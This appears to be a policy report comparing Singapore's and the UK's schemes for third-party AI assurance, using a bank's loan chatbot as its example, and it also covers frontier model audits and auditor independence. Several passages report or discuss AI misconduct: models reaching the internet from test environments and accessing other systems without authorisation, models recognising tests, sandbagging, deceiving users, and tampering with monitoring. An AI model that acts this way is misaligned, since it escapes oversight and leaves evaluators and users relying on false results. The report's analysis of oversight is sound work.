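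| Who selects the assessor | The bank, with introductions from the sandbox's organisers | The bank; for AI Live Testing, the FCA chose Advai |
| Who vouches for the assessor | AI Verify Foundation for five testing firms; SAC for certifiers; CREST for security testers | UKAS for certifiers; CREST for security testers; nobody for accuracy tests of chatbots |
| Regulator's part | MAS sets expectations and may observe a sandbox test if the bank agrees | The FCA enforces its existing rules and runs AI Live Testing |
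| Relief from rules | None | None in AI Live Testing; the FCA's original sandbox can relax some FCA rules |
| Cost | The tester's fee, possibly with a subsidy, and staff time | Any tester's fee, and staff time |
| Disclosure | A public case study from the sandbox, with scores optional; nothing from a private test | The names of AI Live Testing participants and general lessons; nothing from a private test |
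| Legal force | Assurance is voluntary; MAS guidelines start in October 2027 and are not law | Assurance is voluntary; the Consumer Duty and senior managers regime bind the bank now |

The UK's power to relax some rules makes little difference here, because a chatbot that explains loans accurately does not need an exemption. The cost may also be similar in both countries, unless Singapore subsidises the test.

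Singapore's main practical advantage is that the bank can start from a list of firms whose methods somebody has checked. The list may leave out some good firms, but a bank that has never bought an AI test would find it much easier to compare five checked firms than a market of several hundred.

The regulator's involvement could matter more than the list. In Singapore's sandbox, the bank can discover that its chatbot fails one question in ten, fix it and publish a case study without telling MAS the figure. In AI Live Testing, the FCA is involved while the bank discovers the failures. That probably discourages banks with weak products from applying, but it also lets the FCA see directly what goes wrong, whereas IMDA learns this only if participants choose to share it.

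MAS has set out organisational tasks, such as assigning responsibility for AI, and given banks time to prepare. The FCA relies on general rules that it can enforce today, so a British bank has a stronger duty but less detail about how to fulfil it. A bank in both countries could reasonably use the MAS expectations as a checklist for its British chatbot, since the records MAS expects would also help a senior manager show that she took reasonable steps.

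### Firms first or people first

Both governments consider the market for AI assurance immature, but they reached opposite conclusions about whether to accredit firms now. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation describes specialist testing services as in "nascent supply" and treats the difficulty of choosing a tester as a reason to accredit some now. The UK government judged the market "not yet mature enough" to get the full benefit of accrediting firms, and chose to develop skills and a future profession first.

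Singapore's order is useful because banks are already buying tests. If they had to wait for an international standard, they would choose testers by reputation or price in the meantime. Examining real firms also helps the foundation find where its guidance is vague. For instance, two applicants might measure invented facts in incompatible ways and both cite the Starter Kit in support. Mistakes need not last, because each accreditation expires after 12 months.

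Accreditation could make the testing methods behind it look more settled than they are. A purchasing manager who sees "accredited" may not know that the foundation wrote the criteria itself. The programme also invites firms that did well in the first year to help shape standards. This gives them some influence over what counts as good testing, and they may favour the methods they already sell.

The UK's sequence avoids officially endorsing methods that may be obsolete in two years, and it should produce people who can tell a client when no good method exists. It could also increase the supply of testers. Singapore's programme does this less directly because a firm must already be competent when it applies.

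But the UK's approach offers little to a bank that needs a tester this winter, because the consortium's first deliverables are not due until around June 2027. The roadmap suggested that certifying assurance firms' management systems might be the most feasible way to improve quality in the near term. Such a certificate would show that a firm keeps its records in order, but the bank mainly wants to know whether the firm can write good test questions.

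For this bank, Singapore's order is more useful in December 2026. The UK's might be more useful in five years, if the profession attracts enough members and buyers insist on hiring them. Both countries can move beyond their starting points, and they already differ less than the roadmap implies, because UKAS and SAC both accredit certifiers of AI management systems.

### Does a certificate count in the other country?

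An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the best chance of being accepted in both countries. UKAS and SAC both belonged to the international recognition agreements for certification bodies that the Global Accreditation Cooperation has since taken over. A British customer who trusts UKAS therefore has grounds to trust a certificate from a SAC-accredited certifier, and the bank should not need a second audit just to get a certificate under UKAS accreditation.

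Recognition still has three limits. Accreditation bodies sign these agreements for particular kinds of work, so the bank should check that both have signed for ISO/IEC 42001, not just for management systems in general. The agreements bind only the accreditation bodies, so customers and regulators can still ask for more. A certificate for the Singapore lending division does not cover a separate team in London, however widely others recognise it.

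Accreditation by the AI Verify Foundation appears to fall outside these agreements because the foundation is not a national accreditation body. A London bank can still give it some weight, as it might a good reference from a previous client. CREST's accreditation has a similar status in both countries, since its value depends on buyers' trust in CREST.

If SAC later accredited AI testers as laboratories, UKAS would have a formal basis for treating that accreditation as equivalent to its own.

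Even if the other country fully recognised the tester, some of its results would not be useful there. If the chatbot has the same model and filters in both countries, the bank can probably reuse much of the evidence about attacks. But an accuracy score from 500 questions about Singapore's loan terms is little guide to how accurately the chatbot answers questions about British terms. The bank would do better to commission one set of attacks for the shared parts and a separate set of repayment questions for each country.

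The two governments signed a memorandum in November 2024 to bring their AI safety institutes closer together and work towards common standards. In November 2025, MAS and the FCA announced a partnership on AI in finance, under which they plan to share what they learn and support joint testing. These arrangements could help the two countries agree on test methods, but they do not require either country to accept the other's testers, certificates or reports.

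The European Union has gone further and made outside assessment compulsory for some AI systems. Under its AI Act, AI in a regulated product such as a medical device generally follows that product's existing checks, which often involve an outside assessor called a notified body. Makers of certain biometric systems also need a notified body unless they apply recognised standards in full. Providers assess their own systems for most other high-risk uses on the Act's list, including judging a person's creditworthiness. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If the bank offered its chatbot in Ireland, it would have to make clear to customers that they are dealing with a machine, as the Act has required since August 2026. It would not need a notified body, even if the chatbot began to score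 borrowers.

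## Do these schemes cover the most capable AI models?

In either country, the bank's tester would examine the loan chatbot. The foundation model it is built on also runs in many other products, and some of that model's risks have nothing to do with loans. For example, the model might help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. Such risks are greatest in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

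Singapore's assurance sandbox tests only applications, so a developer could not enter a bare foundation model. The AI Verify Foundation accredits testing firms for the same kind of work. The UK government's roadmap is aimed at the general market, where buyers want to know that a product works as intended. Its innovation fund has some focus on highly capable systems, but its plans for an assurance profession would apply to the whole industry.

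### What a test of the chatbot misses

Suppose the foundation model complies with 20% of requests for help with fraud, and the bank's filters stop 95% of the resulting answers. The tester will get a harmful answer to 1% of such requests (0.20 × 0.05). That figure is correct for the bank's chatbot, but another company using the same model without filters would have a rate of 20% and would not learn this from the bank's report.

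A tester who could switch off the filters would see the 20%. An application test can therefore reveal a weakness in the model if it appears in the kind of conversation the application handles. But the bank's tester has no reason to look for unrelated abilities. In April 2026, the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws across all major operating systems and web browsers (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). Five hundred questions about early repayment would not have uncovered that ability, and most of the people it put at risk would never use the bank's chatbot.

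Some harm happens before there is an application to test, so a test commissioned by a deployer would come too late to prevent it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, recounts four cases reported by Anthropic in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents.

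*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by one part of it. An auditor might examine a developer's public chatbot while a riskier model, with wider permissions, runs inside the company. The developer might change a filter or connect a new tool after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat might still do harm when other software splits the task into many innocent-looking steps. A company might also protect its public service well but its model weights badly, so a thief could run a stolen copy without the safeguards.

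An alarming report on the foundation model also would not prove that the bank's chatbot was unsafe, because a model with dangerous abilities may be low-risk inside a tightly controlled product. The bank needs evidence about both the model and the chatbot.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 to test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and the risk of misuse, often before their release. The institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and publishes its methods and findings through Inspect, its open-source testing platform, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. It is a third party because it neither builds the models nor sells assessments of them, but it is a government research body and does not certify that a model is safe.

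Early testing gives a developer time to fix problems before the public can exploit them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. But the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and it could not stop a release if it found something alarming.

The UK AI Security Institute temporarily lost some of its access to new models in autumn 2026. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1. An American official said the reason was "because they're American companies", and that the US wanted to secure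 its own systems before sharing the models with partners.

The White House then reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The institute probably waited longer for Mythos 5.1, since Anthropic had withheld it before the first report appeared. The episode also showed that a developer's willingness may not be enough, because its own government can object.

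The US government has been expanding its own testing. In May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes an order that created a framework, also voluntary, under which developers can give the government access to frontier models 30 days before release.

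### Singapore's institute and the Microsoft agreement

In 2024, Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI Safety Institute. The institute works on guidance for testing applications and has run joint tests of agents with its counterparts abroad. Like the UK, Singapore depends largely on American companies for access to frontier models.

IMDA signed a memorandum with Microsoft on 12 June 2026. They will jointly develop ways to test AI models, including how safely the models work in different languages, and share good practice. They will also explore ways to get access to frontier models for safety and security testing. Lee links the agreement to the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected firms.

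Microsoft is an odd choice of partner for this purpose, as IMDA partly acknowledged, because it is not a leading frontier developer like Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. IMDA pointed out that Microsoft has its own model and offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic through its cloud service. That access would be enough to check whether a released model refuses harmful requests as reliably in Malay as in English. It is less likely to let Singapore examine another company's model before release, which a government would want to do if the model could find flaws in its power grid.

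The memorandum therefore covers initial work on methods and may or may not lead to access. Microsoft has signed similar agreements with the British and American institutes.

### Should the UK institute take on more?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the British institute can no longer take early access for granted and should develop work that does not depend on it. They want it to support the domestic assurance industry. With sustained funding, Inspect could become the standard tool that testing firms use, which would lower the cost of entering the market. The institute could also help write the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, where the government may insist on British assessors. UKAS would then approve the firms that met those requirements.

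This would connect frontier testing with the ordinary assurance market. A firm testing a water company's AI, for example, could use methods the institute developed on the most capable models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also suggest research into how to verify claims about AI systems, identify agents and trace their actions. They recognise that a role in the assurance market would go beyond the institute's present remit, and that ministers would have to widen it.

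They make the market look stronger than it is by attributing the whole assurance industry's jobs and output to firms and think tanks that grew up around the institute, and by giving the roadmap's 2035 forecast as a forecast for 2030. Their argument about access does not depend on these figures.

The best reason to keep the AI Security Institute's present role is that few other British bodies could do its work. BSI, UKAS, the National Physical Laboratory and the new consortium already serve the wider market, while testing an unreleased frontier model takes rare skills and the developer's trust. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping the UK in touch with the US and China as they develop more powerful agents. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves call its technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. Helping small firms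 to use Inspect would take engineers away from testing models. Developers might also become more guarded if the institute began to set requirements for the industry.

A wider role would make the institute useful when developers withhold their models, but it would not restore access to them. Parliament could require developers to submit their models, but a British law could probably do no more than delay a release in Britain, and a company under pressure from Washington might accept the delay. Supporting Inspect and helping with a few demanding procurement standards seems worthwhile if the government pays for extra staff, but not if it takes people away from model testing.

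### Outside auditors for six American companies

President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. According to Mascellino, the accord calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to have:

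- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended), including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same;
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

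On 3 December, the White House published deadlines for the companies. By 31 December, they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

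The deadline for hiring the auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards they will check. Those standards are also internal. As in a management-system audit, an auditor could therefore find that a developer followed its own rules without judging whether they were strict enough.

Neither Mascellino nor Stan reports a minimum level of access for the auditors or a duty to publish what they find, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a narrow scope. Even so, six large developers have publicly accepted that an outsider should check their controls, and in January a journalist or a director can ask who the auditor is and what it may see. Good answers would help the bank in the running example, which now has to rely mostly on its supplier's word about the foundation model.

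The accord came two weeks after the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), which surveys the many American proposals from state and federal legislators, the executive branch and industry. The Center, a digital rights non-profit, expects outside assessors to reduce conflicts of interest and bring more varied expertise. It also warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Requiring assessments by law therefore doesn't ensure that the tests are valid.

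The proposals differ on how much to leave to developers. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* says New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, leaves the use of outside assessors almost entirely to developers, and calls for mandatory independent assessment. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, is more cautious. It says outside assessment can complement the work of internal teams "where appropriate".

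OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework that includes third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the most important requirements, including the audits, depend on earlier steps that the blueprint does not spell out. The accord has a similar problem with its auditors and standards. Evaluation capacity is also short. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that no public or private institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale.

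On 30 November 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a Manchester Compact, an international agreement that would include independent checks on AI, along with human oversight and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The UK plans to pursue it during its G20 presidency in 2027. Governments would still have to agree on who does the checking and what developers must show them.

### How much access a frontier auditor needs

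An "independent audit" could mean three weeks of sending prompts to a model or several years of work inside the company that developed it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell which kind of audit was done. Their paper acknowledges that its cost figures are rough guesses.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
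| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Prompts to several versions of one system, with the option to switch off some safeguards; a little internal information | Abilities that take skill to draw out; other systems; anything the company hides |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; safety documents, incident records and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; secret training; sophisticated fraud |
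| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The full inner workings of all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records across the company's computing hardware; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

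A developer might claim that its model can't reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. With limited assurance, auditors run their own tests for a few weeks and report that they found no evidence against the claim. They take the developer's word about how it trained the model. With moderate assurance, they also repeat some of the developer's tests, check whether managers followed the release rules, and confirm that the model they studied is the one customers use.

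High assurance covers the possibility that the developer has an undisclosed model. Auditors would check how the company used its computing power, because a large secret training run would leave a gap in the records. At the highest level, they would examine the hardware that produces the records instead of trusting the records themselves. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to verifying an arms control treaty, and suggest that a US-China agreement on AI safety might need it.

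They recommend limited assurance as the minimum for all frontier AI, and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered limited assurance achievable and expected moderate assurance to be feasible by mid-year with enough investment. They thought the other two levels might be ready in 2027 at the earliest.

On this scale, the 30 days of early access in the American framework allow limited assurance at best. An auditor hired under the accord could reach the moderate level, but would need months of work, access to internal documents and interviews across the company. That auditor would also lack specialist accreditation. The paper assumes accredited auditors from the moderate level upwards and recommends creating a programme to accredit them. Singapore's accreditation programme covers application testing, and the UKAS scheme for AI covers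 certifiers of management systems.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would get more work if auditing increased, which is a reason for caution about how much auditing the paper recommends. Its list of what each level can miss is still useful, because few organisations that sell evaluations volunteer this information.

Developers reasonably object to deep access because an auditor could leak or lose the model. One answer is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, aiming to protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests. So far, the approach has worked only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

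### When a model recognises the test

Recent models often detect when someone is testing them, so a clean result may show only how a model behaves during a test.

If an evaluator gives a model 1,000 opportunities to deceive a user and the model takes none of them, the 95% upper bound on the rate of deception is about 0.3%, provided all 1,000 resemble real use. If the model recognised 900 of them as tests, only the other 100 provide much evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the bound rises to about 3%. The true position could be worse, because the evaluator may not know which 100 the model failed to recognise. Scenarios that let a model do something drastic also tend to be the most contrived, so those 100 may be mostly mild.

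Failures remain more informative than passes, because a model that deceives a user in a test has shown that it can, although it might have treated the scenario as fiction. Tests of ability have a different weakness, known as sandbagging. A model may deliberately perform below its best, so a low score on a hacking test could mean that it can't hack or that it held back.

Evaluators can build tests from records of real use, compare the results with monitoring after release, or look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. The bank's tester will not have the access needed to look inside the model, which Brundage and colleagues place at the moderate level and above. But a test question about early repayment can look exactly like one from a customer. Test recognition should therefore distort the chatbot's accuracy score much less than it distorts a frontier evaluation in which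 evaluators leave a password accessible to see whether the model uses it.

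## Can an assessor paid by the firm it assesses be independent?

In both countries, the bank in the running example normally chooses and pays the firm that tests its chatbot, and decides whether to hire it again. Suppose two testers bid for the work. One writes hard questions and usually reports accuracy of about 91%, while the other writes easier ones and usually reports 96%. If the bank's managers want a report to show their board or the FCA, they have a reason to pick the second tester. The first then has a reason to make its questions easier before its next bid.

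A tester can be lenient without lying. It can leave out questions about missed payments, ask more about topics the chatbot handles well, or let its model grader accept vague answers. It can also give the bank a few weeks to fix the chatbot and then report only the second round of tests. Each of these choices is sometimes legitimate, so leniency is hard to prove. The best evidence on how much such conflicts of interest matter comes from other industries.

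### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly outside audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

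Despite these safeguards, plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly $800. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

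1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900 per plant, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, without warning the plants and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

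Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would look compliant without looking too good. The table gives the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

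| | Auditors' readings | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system reduced this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. This made the reports far more useful to the regulator, although some false reporting continued, as the gap between 39% and 14% in the table shows.

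Plants under the new system then reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the small difference in air pollution could have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

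The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made the largest reductions. The regulator's penalties probably explain why. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than one in ten cases when a reading was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than seven in ten when it was over ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore led to lower pollution because the regulator was willing to shut plants down. Singapore's sandbox has no equivalent, since even its organisers do not see the scores by default.

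Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and that the lower pollution was worth about $7,300. They counted only part of what the plants spent on cleaning up, and they could not tell whether the benefits would last beyond two years. The colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors too.

### Which change made the difference?

The experiment tested the whole package at once, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. There were too few plants to test the parts separately, and the researchers doubted that some of them would work alone. A central fund achieves little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor. The same is true of random assignment if the fee is too low to pay for measurements, and without repeat checks an auditor could take a higher fee without doing the work.

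Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. This makes it less likely that the result came only from better firms joining the new system, or that extra income alone made firms more careful, because they could have spent that income on better work at all their plants. A related comparison, which adjusted for the repeat checks but used far fewer readings, found a difference in the same direction but was not conclusive.

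Some evidence also suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. Reported pollution under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped when the bonus began, while reports under the old system stayed roughly flat. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so the researchers could not rule out some other change that season as the cause.

### When factories pay for their own inspections

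In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, weeks after auditors certified that it met SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of the workers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) cites the case as a reason to study what affects how many problems auditors report.

One study covered 16,795 audits that a large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked whether factories followed the labour codes of the brands they supplied, on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety. They recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

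| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or an agent paid, compared with the brand paying | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained team member had taken one more course | 2% more |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | About 5% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |

These figures compare audits of the same factory, so they do not simply reflect lasting differences between good and bad factories. However, nobody chose at random who would pay, and nobody repeated the audits to count the violations the auditors had missed. Fewer recorded violations might mean that the auditor was lenient or that the factory had improved.

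The 8% difference, about 0.6 of a violation per audit, is small compared with the effect in Gujarat. The brands usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid may have had little power to replace the auditor. Paying the auditor may therefore matter less than being able to choose one. The comparison is loose because the Gujarat study counted false readings and the other counted recorded violations. But this explanation fits research cited by Duflo and colleagues, which compared credit ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by those companies and an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

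Training is a cheaper way to improve audits than changing who pays. About four extra training courses were associated with the same increase in recorded violations as having the brand pay for the audit. Postgraduate degrees made no clear difference. More experienced teams recorded more violations, although each extra year of experience added less.

The findings on gender may not apply to chatbot tests. Auditors told the researchers that factory workers, who were mostly women, spoke more openly to women, and a chatbot test involves few such interviews.

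### What the Singapore and UK schemes do about it

Singapore's sandbox lets the deployer choose its tester. AI Verify Foundation tells testing firms that they can get "introduced to potential customers" and acknowledges that they may use the sandbox to "drive commercial outcomes". This is a sensible way to build a market, but it means that a tester's first report also serves to win it more business. The planned subsidy would go to the deployer, so it would lower the deployer's costs without making the tester less dependent on the deployer.

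The accreditation programme does not clearly require testers to be independent of their clients. The criteria that AI Verify Foundation published before the launch have five headings, and none expressly covers such independence. AsiaOne mentions only technical, operational and financial evaluations. The evaluators might consider conflicts of interest when they check a firm's good standing, but the bank should not assume so. The financial check could help indirectly, since a tester with healthy finances can better afford to lose a client.

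In the UK, the rules are strictest for certifiers of AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 bars them from giving clients company-specific advice, and UKAS checks how they protect their impartiality, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier. For the rest of the market, a consortium led by BCS is writing a voluntary code that will cover independence. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described AI assurance as fragmented and its efforts as largely ad hoc, so until the code exists, the bank has to put its own rules in the contract. AI Live Testing is a partial exception because the FCA chose the technical partner, Advai, and participants cannot replace it with a more lenient one.

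Firms that both advise and assess have a further conflict. In Singapore's sandbox, the tester often helps the deployer choose the risks and the pass mark, and the qualifying criteria do not stop it from selling repairs as well. A tester that recommended a new filter for a chatbot would be judging its own advice when it tested the chatbot again. American law restricts the other services that financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI testers would deprive deployers of some useful help, because the firm that found a fault often understands it best. A reasonable compromise would be to let the tester explain each failure but have someone else design the repair.

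The client also controls what the tester can see. A bank that dislikes a tester's questions could delay access to its logs or offer a staging copy that works better than the live chatbot. The tester could cite the UK consortium's planned list of information for assessors when requesting access, but the list can't force the bank to cooperate. The contract should specify the tester's access before testing starts, and the report should state what the bank refused to provide.

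This dependence can be worse for frontier models, because an evaluator may be able to reach an unreleased model only through the company that developed it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. In his invented example, a company offers an evaluator a job during the evaluation, at four times his current salary. The evaluator fears that he will lose both the job and any further invitations if his report is critical.

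The example shows that the rules would allow such a conflict, but it isn't evidence that anyone has behaved this way. The point about access is harder to rebut, since even the UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. Private evaluators may also need the company's money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as relatively small and therefore at risk of depending financially on the companies they evaluate.

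### The case for letting clients choose

Gujarat's plants had to file an audit or risk closure, so many of them wanted one only to meet the requirement. A bank that volunteers for a test may want to find its chatbot's faults before customers do, and a lenient tester would then be a waste of money. Keeping scores confidential helps, because the bank gains little from a flattering score that no outsider sees. If the bank had to accept a tester chosen by a government body, it might forgo outside testing.

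This is a good argument for leaving private diagnostic tests alone, but it is weaker once the bank wants to show the report to somebody. A high score becomes valuable in itself if it can reassure a regulator or help a senior manager prove that she took reasonable steps. Even if the report stays inside the bank, the team that built the chatbot may choose the tester and hope to impress the directors.

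Testers also have reputations to protect. If a chatbot fails badly soon after a tester has passed it, other banks may avoid that tester. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat, but the higher fees weren't enough to keep auditors there honest. Reputation keeps testers honest only if buyers find out who was wrong. In AI testing they often can't, because the reports are confidential and the chatbot may have changed by the time it fails.

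Accreditation can keep out incompetent firms without removing a competent firm's reason to please its clients. The auditors in Gujarat were certified and could lose their certification for false reports, but this threat had little effect because the regulator assumed the reports were unreliable and barely reviewed them. UKAS checks certifiers more actively, but the files it reviews can look complete even if the auditor asked easy questions. Singapore's foundation re-examines accredited firms each year, but its published description of the process does not include repeating tests on clients' systems.

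### Changing who chooses and who pays

The Center for Democracy and Technology sees value in outside assessment, but its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The paper says New York City's audit law for hiring tools appears too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

The American proposals that CDT reviews would create different conflicts. Some would set up several private bodies to certify models, and developers could then pick the one that suited them unless somebody else made the choice. Others would create a single testing body, which would prevent this but leave every company dependent on one organisation's competence. A third idea is to place outside assessors within AI companies. They would see more, but they would work every day beside the people they were judging, and familiarity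 may have been one reason returning auditors recorded fewer violations in the factory study.

Singapore could try assignment fairly easily, because the AI Verify Foundation already makes introductions. The foundation could choose a firm with the right scope for any test whose results the bank wanted to publish. The bank could object to a firm that worked for a competitor, but it could not pick the replacement. With only five accredited firms, sometimes only one might be suitable. Assignment could also produce worse tests if the chosen firm knew little about lending. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an assessor for longer than a year if it needs time to learn a client's business.

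Pooled fees would complete the separation between deployers and testers, because deployers would pay into a fund, which would pay the tester whatever the result. A flat fee worked in Gujarat because the audits were similar. In Singapore's pilot, the work ranged from about 30 hours to several hundred, so the fund would need several price bands and somebody to decide which applied. A voluntary fund might also attract few contributors. Singapore could begin by paying its planned subsidy directly to assigned testers, which would require no levy.

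A bank that buys a finished chatbot from a vendor can avoid much of the conflict of interest by commissioning the test itself. The bank will bear the consequences of any faults, so it has more reason than the vendor to want them found. But ten banks might each pay for a similar test of the same product. They could share one test if the vendor agreed to give the tester access.

Rotation is simpler but probably weaker. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, and the factory study links a returning auditor to only 4% fewer violations. A fixed term removes the hope of renewal, at least from that client, but each new tester has to learn the application and connect to it. Keeping the firm and changing some of its staff would take less work, but the firm would still want to keep the client.

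### Checking the tester's work

Publishing the assessor's report would let outsiders judge whether a test was too easy. CDT (2025) recommends that assessors disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined. For the bank's chatbot, the report could include a sample of the questions while keeping the rest secret for later tests. It should not include a working attack that the bank has yet to block. Publication also makes a high score more valuable, which increases the pressure on the tester. Publishing more would therefore work best alongside assignment or repeat tests.

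An accreditation body that saw all the scores could check for results clustered just inside the passing limit, the pattern that exposed Gujarat's auditors. If the pass mark was 95% and nearly all of one firm's clients scored 95% or 96%, the body should ask why. The firm might be innocent, because many deployers keep making repairs until they just pass. Only a repeat test could show whether the firm had inflated the scores.

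A law could give testers a stronger financial reason to be careful by making them liable to customers who lose money because of a negligent report. At present, a tester can use its contract to limit what it owes the bank, and outsiders can take a long time to establish that an assessor owes them anything, as the PIP case showed. Such a law would probably raise fees, narrow the tests and leave too few firms willing to examine the riskiest products, where outside testing is most needed. Limiting liability to serious misconduct, such as inventing results, would avoid most of these problems but would not make a tester liable for choosing easy questions.

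Repeat tests address leniency more directly. Suppose a tester expects to lose £9,000 in future profit if it correctly fails a client. If a second firm repeats one test in five and catches 80% of the false passes it retests, a false pass has a 16% chance of being caught. The penalty then has to exceed £56,250 (£9,000 / 0.16) to make leniency unprofitable. If the second firm repeats only one test in fifty, the penalty has to exceed £562,500. A small firm might go bankrupt before paying that much, so frequent checks with moderate penalties are more practical.

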